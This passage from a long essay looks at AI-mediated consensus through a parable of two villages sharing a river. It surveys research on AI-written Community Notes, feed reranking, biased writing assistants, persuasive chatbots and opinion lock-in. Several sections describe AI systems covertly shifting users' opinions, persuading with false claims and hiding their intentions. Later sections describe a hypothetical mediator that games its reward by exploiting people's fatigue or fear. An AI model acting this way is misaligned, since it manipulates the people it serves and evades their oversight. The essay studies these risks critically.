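Organised groups can also interfere with the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and was rated helpful within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note was no longer rated helpful. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel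 and another.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both AI systems and people should write notes, but only people should rate them. X adopted this approach in September 2025. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes by mid-November, more than any other contributor in that period. According to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

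In June 2026, a single AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52 per cent of the Community Notes shown publicly on X. The Community Notes team at X's owner, SpaceXAI, built it from the company's Grok models. Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI systems began writing them. AI systems seem to have added to people's work more than they replaced it. Among posts with a visible note, 42 per cent had no note from a person, and 30 per cent had none from an AI system.

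R Street found that 18.0 per cent of notes written by AI reached the public, about twice the rate for notes written by people. This comparison favours the AI systems, because they choose among posts that users have already flagged, and X lets them write more notes if their earlier ones did well.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. They compared 1,614 notes that their own AI system wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

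Only 13 per cent of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker point out that the AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When they used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many would have been shown was too small to be reliable.

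Indicator objects that X promised to broaden the range of voices but has given a few operators a great deal of power. Keith Coleman, who leads the programme, answered that people clearly value the AI notes. Contributors can still reject any note, so the operators can't publish whatever they like. But SpaceXAI trains its AI note writer on what raters have found helpful, and filters out drafts that another model predicts they will dislike. A system that gets very good at winning approval could also get good at making a mistake sound neutral. The studies of accuracy that Miller and colleagues cite mostly predate AI writers, so somebody needs to check the accuracy of the new notes as well as their ratings.

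### Less hostility in the feed

Community Notes adds a note to a post without changing the rest of the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts in the feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a later version in 2025.

The 1,256 people who completed the study were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the American election campaign of summer 2024. Each installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feed to a language model. The model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that showed at least four signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw at the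 start.

After three days with unchanged feeds, the researchers altered some participants' feeds for a week. In an experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a second experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that broadly matched the reader's own politics. The other participants kept their usual feeds for comparison.

Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards people in the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The effects are small and uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.11-degree difference with about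 three years of growing hostility between American parties, which implies that warmth has been falling by only about 0.7 degrees a year.

The study is still good evidence that a feed can cause hostility, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random and the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference was gone by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they shared posts. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by showing fewer hostile posts, although a larger study could reveal a small loss.

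Piccardi and colleagues measured hostility and emotions, not views on policy. A Democrat could rate Republicans two degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer and still disagree with them as much as ever about taxes. Warmer feelings also don't guarantee that people have become more peaceful. Ovadya and Thorburn mention a study in which an intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence.

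### Help with wording

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that tried to improve the arguments themselves. In October 2022, 1,574 Americans chatted online about gun laws with people who disagreed with them. In some pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, a language model now long out of date. Before that person sent certain messages, GPT-3 suggested three ways to rephrase them. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send a suggestion, edit it, or keep their own words. Participants accepted two thirds of the suggestions.

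The assistant mainly benefited the other person in the chat. Partners of people who got at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on how understood and respected they felt. They also scored 2.5 points higher on *democratic reciprocity*, the willingness to respect opponents and listen to them. This second gain rose to about 6 points in conversations that included all four planned suggestions. But fewer than half of the participants were in chats that lasted that long, so the larger figure describes people who were willing to keep talking. Those who used the assistant also became more willing to respect opponents, but they didn't enjoy the conversation more.

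Argyle and colleagues also measured agreement on policy. Views on gun laws shifted slightly in all the conversations, and the assistant made no difference to the shift. The researchers had expected and welcomed this result, because they wanted to improve the conversation without pushing anyone towards a particular view.

Nearly three months later, they found no sign that any of the effects had lasted. A brief chat with a stranger may be too little to change how someone treats opponents. A newer model could write better suggestions, but it would probably have to keep offering them for the effects to last. People might then come to doubt their neighbours' politeness. If Lars tells Mina that he can see how much the river matters to her, she may value the remark less once she knows he picked it from a menu.

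*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes a newer experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages to people in group conversations. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to express each person's opinion firmly, even if it was divisive, and not to seek compromise. An assistant can therefore sharpen an argument or soften it, depending on its instructions. The study examines whether people's networks divide by opinion, which is different from whether people are hostile to each other or disagree about policy. For example, the villagers could begin to mix at the market without liking each other more or agreeing about the gate.

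### Bland content and minority complaints

A feed that rewards whatever both sides like may fill up with uncontroversial posts, such as pictures of kittens. Ovadya and Thorburn raise this objection themselves and reply that diverse approval should be only one signal among several. Community Notes largely avoids the problem because a note has to address a particular post, and raters would reject an irrelevant note as unhelpful.

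Community Notes still has a milder version of the problem. R Street found that 11.2 per cent of human-written notes about celebrities and entertainment reached the public, but only 5.7 per cent of those about politics. Political notes may be worse on average, but it is also harder to get both sides to approve of them. Bridging may therefore leave many misleading posts uncorrected on the subjects that divide people most. AI-written notes on politics reached the public more often, at 15.8 per cent.

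A more serious objection is that bridging can let a group block a justified complaint against it. Suppose the upper village has been opening the gate at night, and Mina writes a note reporting this. If all three upper villagers rate the note unhelpful, its note term is 0 and nobody else sees it, even though it is true.

Mina has a veto too. Her single rating kept the note about her village's wastefulness off the board, whereas under majority rule the upper village would have won every time. This helps a minority stop false accusations, but it doesn't help a minority get a true one heard.

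A better reply is that Community Notes hides only the note. Mina can still post her complaint, and people can still read it. A feed that ranked every post by bridging would push the complaint out of sight, so the objection is much stronger against bridging in feeds than in notes.

The choice of raters can also put minorities at a disadvantage. The 2022 version of the algorithm excluded raters from the final scoring if fewer than 66 per cent of their early ratings matched the provisional verdict. Together with a similar rule for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters. Wojcik and colleagues wanted to keep out careless and dishonest raters, but the rule could also exclude people who often disagreed with the consensus for good reasons. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that the way X combines ratings affects both which notes people see and which contributors shape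 public discussion.

Ovadya and Thorburn accept that conflict can drive social change, and that some people think certain divides shouldn't be bridged. They also point out that people on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a minority, so a post that expresses it could win approval from both sides. They argue that bridging should make conflict more productive rather than remove it, and that designers may need to limit which kinds of bridging they encourage. Somebody then has to choose those limits, and the minority may have little say.

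Moving hostile posts lower in the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did, may be fairer to minorities because it doesn't require the other side's approval. Mina's complaint would keep its place if she made it calmly. But one of the eight signs of hostility was social distrust, and people whose neighbours have cheated them for years have good reason to be distrustful and angry. They have some protection because the extension moved only posts that showed four signs, and readers who scroll far enough can still find those posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that the change affected Democratic and Republican readers similarly. To find out whether it was also fair to the posts' writers, researchers would have to look at whose posts were moved and what they were complaining about.

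## When an agreement reached with AI help should count

A feed that hides Mina's complaint leaves her grievance in place, but a more capable system might remove the grievance. Suppose people in both villages use the same AI assistant for letters, news and advice, and its operator has told it to end the river dispute. For two years it suggests slightly gloomier phrases whenever people in the lower village write about farming, and it recommends stories about villagers who did well in town. The lower villagers gradually care less about water. When the upper village offers them a fifth of the river, they happily sign, and nobody touches the gate after that.

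Now suppose the lower village signs the same document for a different reason. An adviser showed its farmers the price of olives, which need little water, and after arguing all winter they planted olive trees. In both stories the villagers want less water and are content with a fifth of the river, so the misalignment score of Kierans and colleagues would fall equally. So whatever is wrong with the first agreement must lie in how the villagers came to accept it.

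An agreement is *engineered* if somebody got people to accept it by a method that would have worked about as well if the terms had been bad for them. The assistant could have talked the lower village out of a fair share as easily as an unfair one, whereas the olive prices would have persuaded nobody if they had been low. An agreement is *legitimate* if people accepted it for reasons they could examine, and that could have led them to refuse. Many agreements fall in between, since human mediators also choose what to say and when to say it.

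Four conditions might keep an AI system from engineering an agreement: the participants know how the system works, they can refuse, they would endorse the process after learning how the system influenced them, and no side controls the system.

### Knowing how the system works

The lower villagers did not know what their assistant was doing, and experiments suggest that people seldom notice. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Those who got suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for their assistant's side as those who wrote alone.

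In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the experiment closely fits the definition of engineering, because the same method moved people in whichever direction the researchers chose.

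Warning people that an AI writing assistant is biased may not reduce its effect on their opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the second, the researchers recorded people's opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, and some weeks later had them write with a biased assistant. They warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in opinion, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

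Labels did little better in Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The 2,012 participants each chose an e-book, and the researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to promote. With an ordinary search engine, 22.4 per cent chose a promoted book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 per cent did. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label added, the figure was 55.5 per cent, and the difference from the unlabelled chatbot could have been due to chance.

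These warnings told people that a system was biased but not how it was influencing them at a given moment. A mediator could disclose much more, for example by showing each village the drafts it had discarded and what it had told the other side. None of these experiments tested that kind of disclosure. Knowing about an influence still seems necessary, because people can't object to one they have never heard of, but a notice at the top of the screen is evidently not enough.

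### Being able to refuse

The lower villagers were free to ignore every suggestion and reject the offer, but refusing suggestions may give little protection. In the first of Williams-Ceci's experiments, about 30 per cent of the people with a biased assistant accepted none of its suggested words, yet Dolan reports that their opinions moved too. The average shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and the assistant had more effect than a plain list of the same arguments.

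A more useful freedom is to keep the system out altogether, or to turn down the deal without suffering for it. If the upper village shuts the gate on anyone who won't talk to the mediator, the lower village's signature means very little. But even a generous right to refuse helps only if people want to use it, and the assistant had already made sure the lower villagers didn't.

### Endorsing the process afterwards

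Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choices. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books the system had promoted and offered the same choice again. At first, between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book. In the groups whose chatbot had pushed certain books, that share fell by about 5 percentage points after the revelation. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up, and the rest still kept it, knowing that their choice had been steered.

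That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers picked the promoted books at random. The chatbot would presumably have left people just as content with other books. People also may not bother to reconsider a choice as small as a book.

The river case raises a deeper difficulty, because the assistant has shaped the attitudes by which the lower villagers would judge it. They no longer care about water, so they may not object even if somebody tells them everything. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that people's acceptance of a justification for political power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance.

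It helps to ask people beforehand as well. Two years earlier, the lower villagers would have refused to let anybody train them out of wanting water. But they might well have agreed to hear an adviser on olives without knowing what they would conclude, as a student enrols at a university without knowing what she will come to believe. A process that people would endorse both before and after it changes them is much harder to abuse. But this test also rules out some changes that people resist at first and are later glad of.

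### Who controls the machine

If the upper village controlled the mediator, it could gain a lot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI systems can shift people's opinions when instructed to. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unpolitical. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.

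In a separate experiment, an AI system and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the fundraisers an extra 7.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. How much listeners suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much was actually false. An AI could therefore use false claims to persuade a village to accept a bad agreement.

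Most of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The two villages could therefore protect themselves fairly easily by voting again some months after they last used the mediator. A second vote wouldn't help against an assistant that people consult every day, because daily use can renew the influence as fast as it fades.

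The AI systems in these experiments were instructed to push a position, as an honest mediator would not be, so the results show what a captured mediator could do. They also suggest that the villages should worry about the companies that supply the models, as well as about each other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rely on the same few models, influence may pass to these companies, which can decide what their models will and won't argue for. Joint ownership by the villages would not solve that problem. On the other hand, cheap persuasion could help a poor village argue its case as effectively as a rich one.

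### Agreement that nobody arranged

People who consult similar models might drift towards the same opinions even if nobody intends it. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five AI models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because debate editors have good reason to invite people who disagree. The models' essays also show what models write on their own, which may differ from what their users come to believe.

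In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them an AI model to use as they liked. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70 per cent in essays that took no side. But because participants chose how much to use the model, those without strong views may have relied on it more.

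In the same paper, the researchers also found that models changed the meaning of essays students had written in 2021, even when asked only to correct the grammar. This should worry anyone who uses a model to tidy up a treaty. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and a model changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

Similar findings go back several years. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but made the stories as a whole more alike. It is harder to tell whether this is happening outside experiments. Researchers often measure similarity by using software to turn each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) show that this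 method can be badly misleading. An earlier study by Liu had suggested that conservatives on Reddit, unlike liberals, began to write more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, and 81 per cent of the difference between the two camps' trends remained, so most of the supposed effect came from comment length. On a corrected measure, the two camps grew more alike between 2019 and 2022 and stopped before ChatGPT came out.

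*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a drift in opinion could become permanent. Models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and learn from those people again. This could lead to *lock-in*, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge, even if it is false.

Suppose 100 villagers each estimate the level of the reservoir and tell an AI adviser, which combines the estimates and reports back. Lars takes the report as independent evidence, although his own estimate went into it. He has now counted his estimate twice. He passes his increased confidence on to the adviser, and everyone else does the same. Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With *n* people, Qiu and colleagues prove that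 the group never settles on the truth if

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

If both weights are 0.2, the product for 100 villagers is 4. They lock in a false level even if they check the gauge every morning, because their false confidence grows faster than their evidence. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25, and they find the true level.

The model assumes that the villagers never talk to each other and never realise that the adviser is repeating their own estimates. But its assumption that people defer to machines is realistic. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and changed their answer about a third of the time when an AI system disagreed.

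Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 artificial people repeatedly consulted an adviser that summarised their views. On all four subjects, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the same small language model simulated both the people and the adviser, so the result may reflect that model's tendencies.

Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. They analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what the users wrote. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at each of three model updates. Over the whole period, however, it fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary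 and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Nobody has yet observed lock-in, though it is a coherent possibility.

### What people lose by agreeing

Unplanned agreement does harm only if the disagreement was worth something. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that disagreement is valuable even to people who are right. Those who silence a dissenter lose the chance to correct a mistake if his opinion is true, and the clearer understanding they would have gained by defending the truth if it is false. Mill thought that most often each side has part of the truth.

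Mill expected more and more questions to be settled as knowledge grew. He thought this both inevitable and indispensable, but he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponents. An AI system could play that role by arguing whichever side nobody in the village takes, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would be most likely to miss the arguments of Mill's lone dissenter. When they asked five models for deliberately varied essays and pooled the results, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 per cent of those that just one person had made.

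Mill's argument applies best to questions that have a right answer. Rawls thought that many questions about how to live would stay open however carefully people reasoned, because the evidence is complicated, people weigh it differently, and they have led different lives. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he called this *reasonable pluralism*. He thought it was the normal result of free institutions, and that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society loyal to one doctrine. On that view, if both villages suddenly came to share a religion, a visitor should ask what caused the change. A persuasive enough machine might now be able to produce that kind of agreement without state force.

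The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to making agreement the goal of politics. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every settlement leaves somebody out, and that calling it a consensus hides this. People who find no outlet for their conflicts in ordinary politics may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies to destroy. She would rather opponents treat each other as *adversaries*, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. By this standard, the lower village should be free to campaign for more water for as long as it likes.

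Mouffe's warning fits the river case well, because the quiet after the assistant's work hides a loss that nobody can now complain about. But open conflict also harms people. The lower village has fewer voters and might lose every contest while its fields stay dry. Somebody who depends on this year's harvest may reasonably prefer a compromise to continued argument.

### Agreeing only on some rules

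People can cooperate without giving up the disagreements that Mill, Rawls and Mouffe wanted to protect. The villages need to agree on how much water passes the gate, who reads the gauge and what happens to cheats, but they can still disagree about religion and farming. Hadfield's groups coordinate on what they will punish while wanting different things. Even Mouffe's adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they disagree about what these require.

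The assistant therefore went far beyond its job, changing what a village cared about when its operator needed only a rule about the gate. A mediator could limit itself to proposing and explaining terms, and leave people to argue about their values among themselves.

This reply works less well when people disagree about the rules themselves. One vote per person, a seemingly neutral rule, gives the upper village control of the river. An agreement on a few rules can also preserve an injustice for as long as an agreement on everything would. Giving the rules an expiry date helps, as does letting people campaign against them until then. But these measures also make it harder to plan. A farmer who plants olive trees has to wait years for a proper crop and would like to know now that the water will still come.

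### A mediator that nobody can check

Suppose that neither village controls the mediator and its developers mean well. They want peace, but they reward the mediator for every agreement that people sign. It may then learn that people sign sooner when they are tired or frightened, or have stopped caring. The gate that kept both channels level by emptying them failed in the same way. Designers of real mediators face a version of this problem, since Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine on how highly people rated its statements. Developers could instead reward agreements that last until the following August, but a mediator might make an agreement last by discouraging complaints.

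The villagers would have trouble catching such a mediator. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its intentions, people's accuracy at picking out the promoted books fell from 17.9 to 9.5 per cent. The chatbot also became less persuasive, but 40.7 per cent of people still chose a promoted book. A mediator that meets each side privately can also tell the two villages different things, and they can't compare what they were told without breaking confidence.

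Using a powerful AI system to bring people together therefore depends partly on human-machine alignment. The villages need a mediator that reports accurately what it has done and doesn't use just any method that produces agreement. They also have to agree on what it should try to do, since "what the villages want" is itself in dispute. They might instruct it to summarise each side in words that side accepts, and to draft only what it would show to both. They have to reach this small agreement themselves before the machine can help with the larger one. People manage this when they hire a human mediator, so it needn't be an obstacle.

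The more the villages have the machine do, the more they depend on it being aligned. Polis, which vTaiwan used in the Uber dispute, mapped people's votes and didn't talk to anybody. The villages could also limit a stronger system. They could hold it to short, slow messages, although in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment an AI under that limit was still about as persuasive as the coached elite debaters were on average. They could forbid it to talk to villagers one at a time and have it only write drafts for them to argue over together. Each limit gives up some of the speed that made the mediator attractive. The two keepers at the sluice were slower still, but each could judge the other from the years of mornings they had spent together at the gate.
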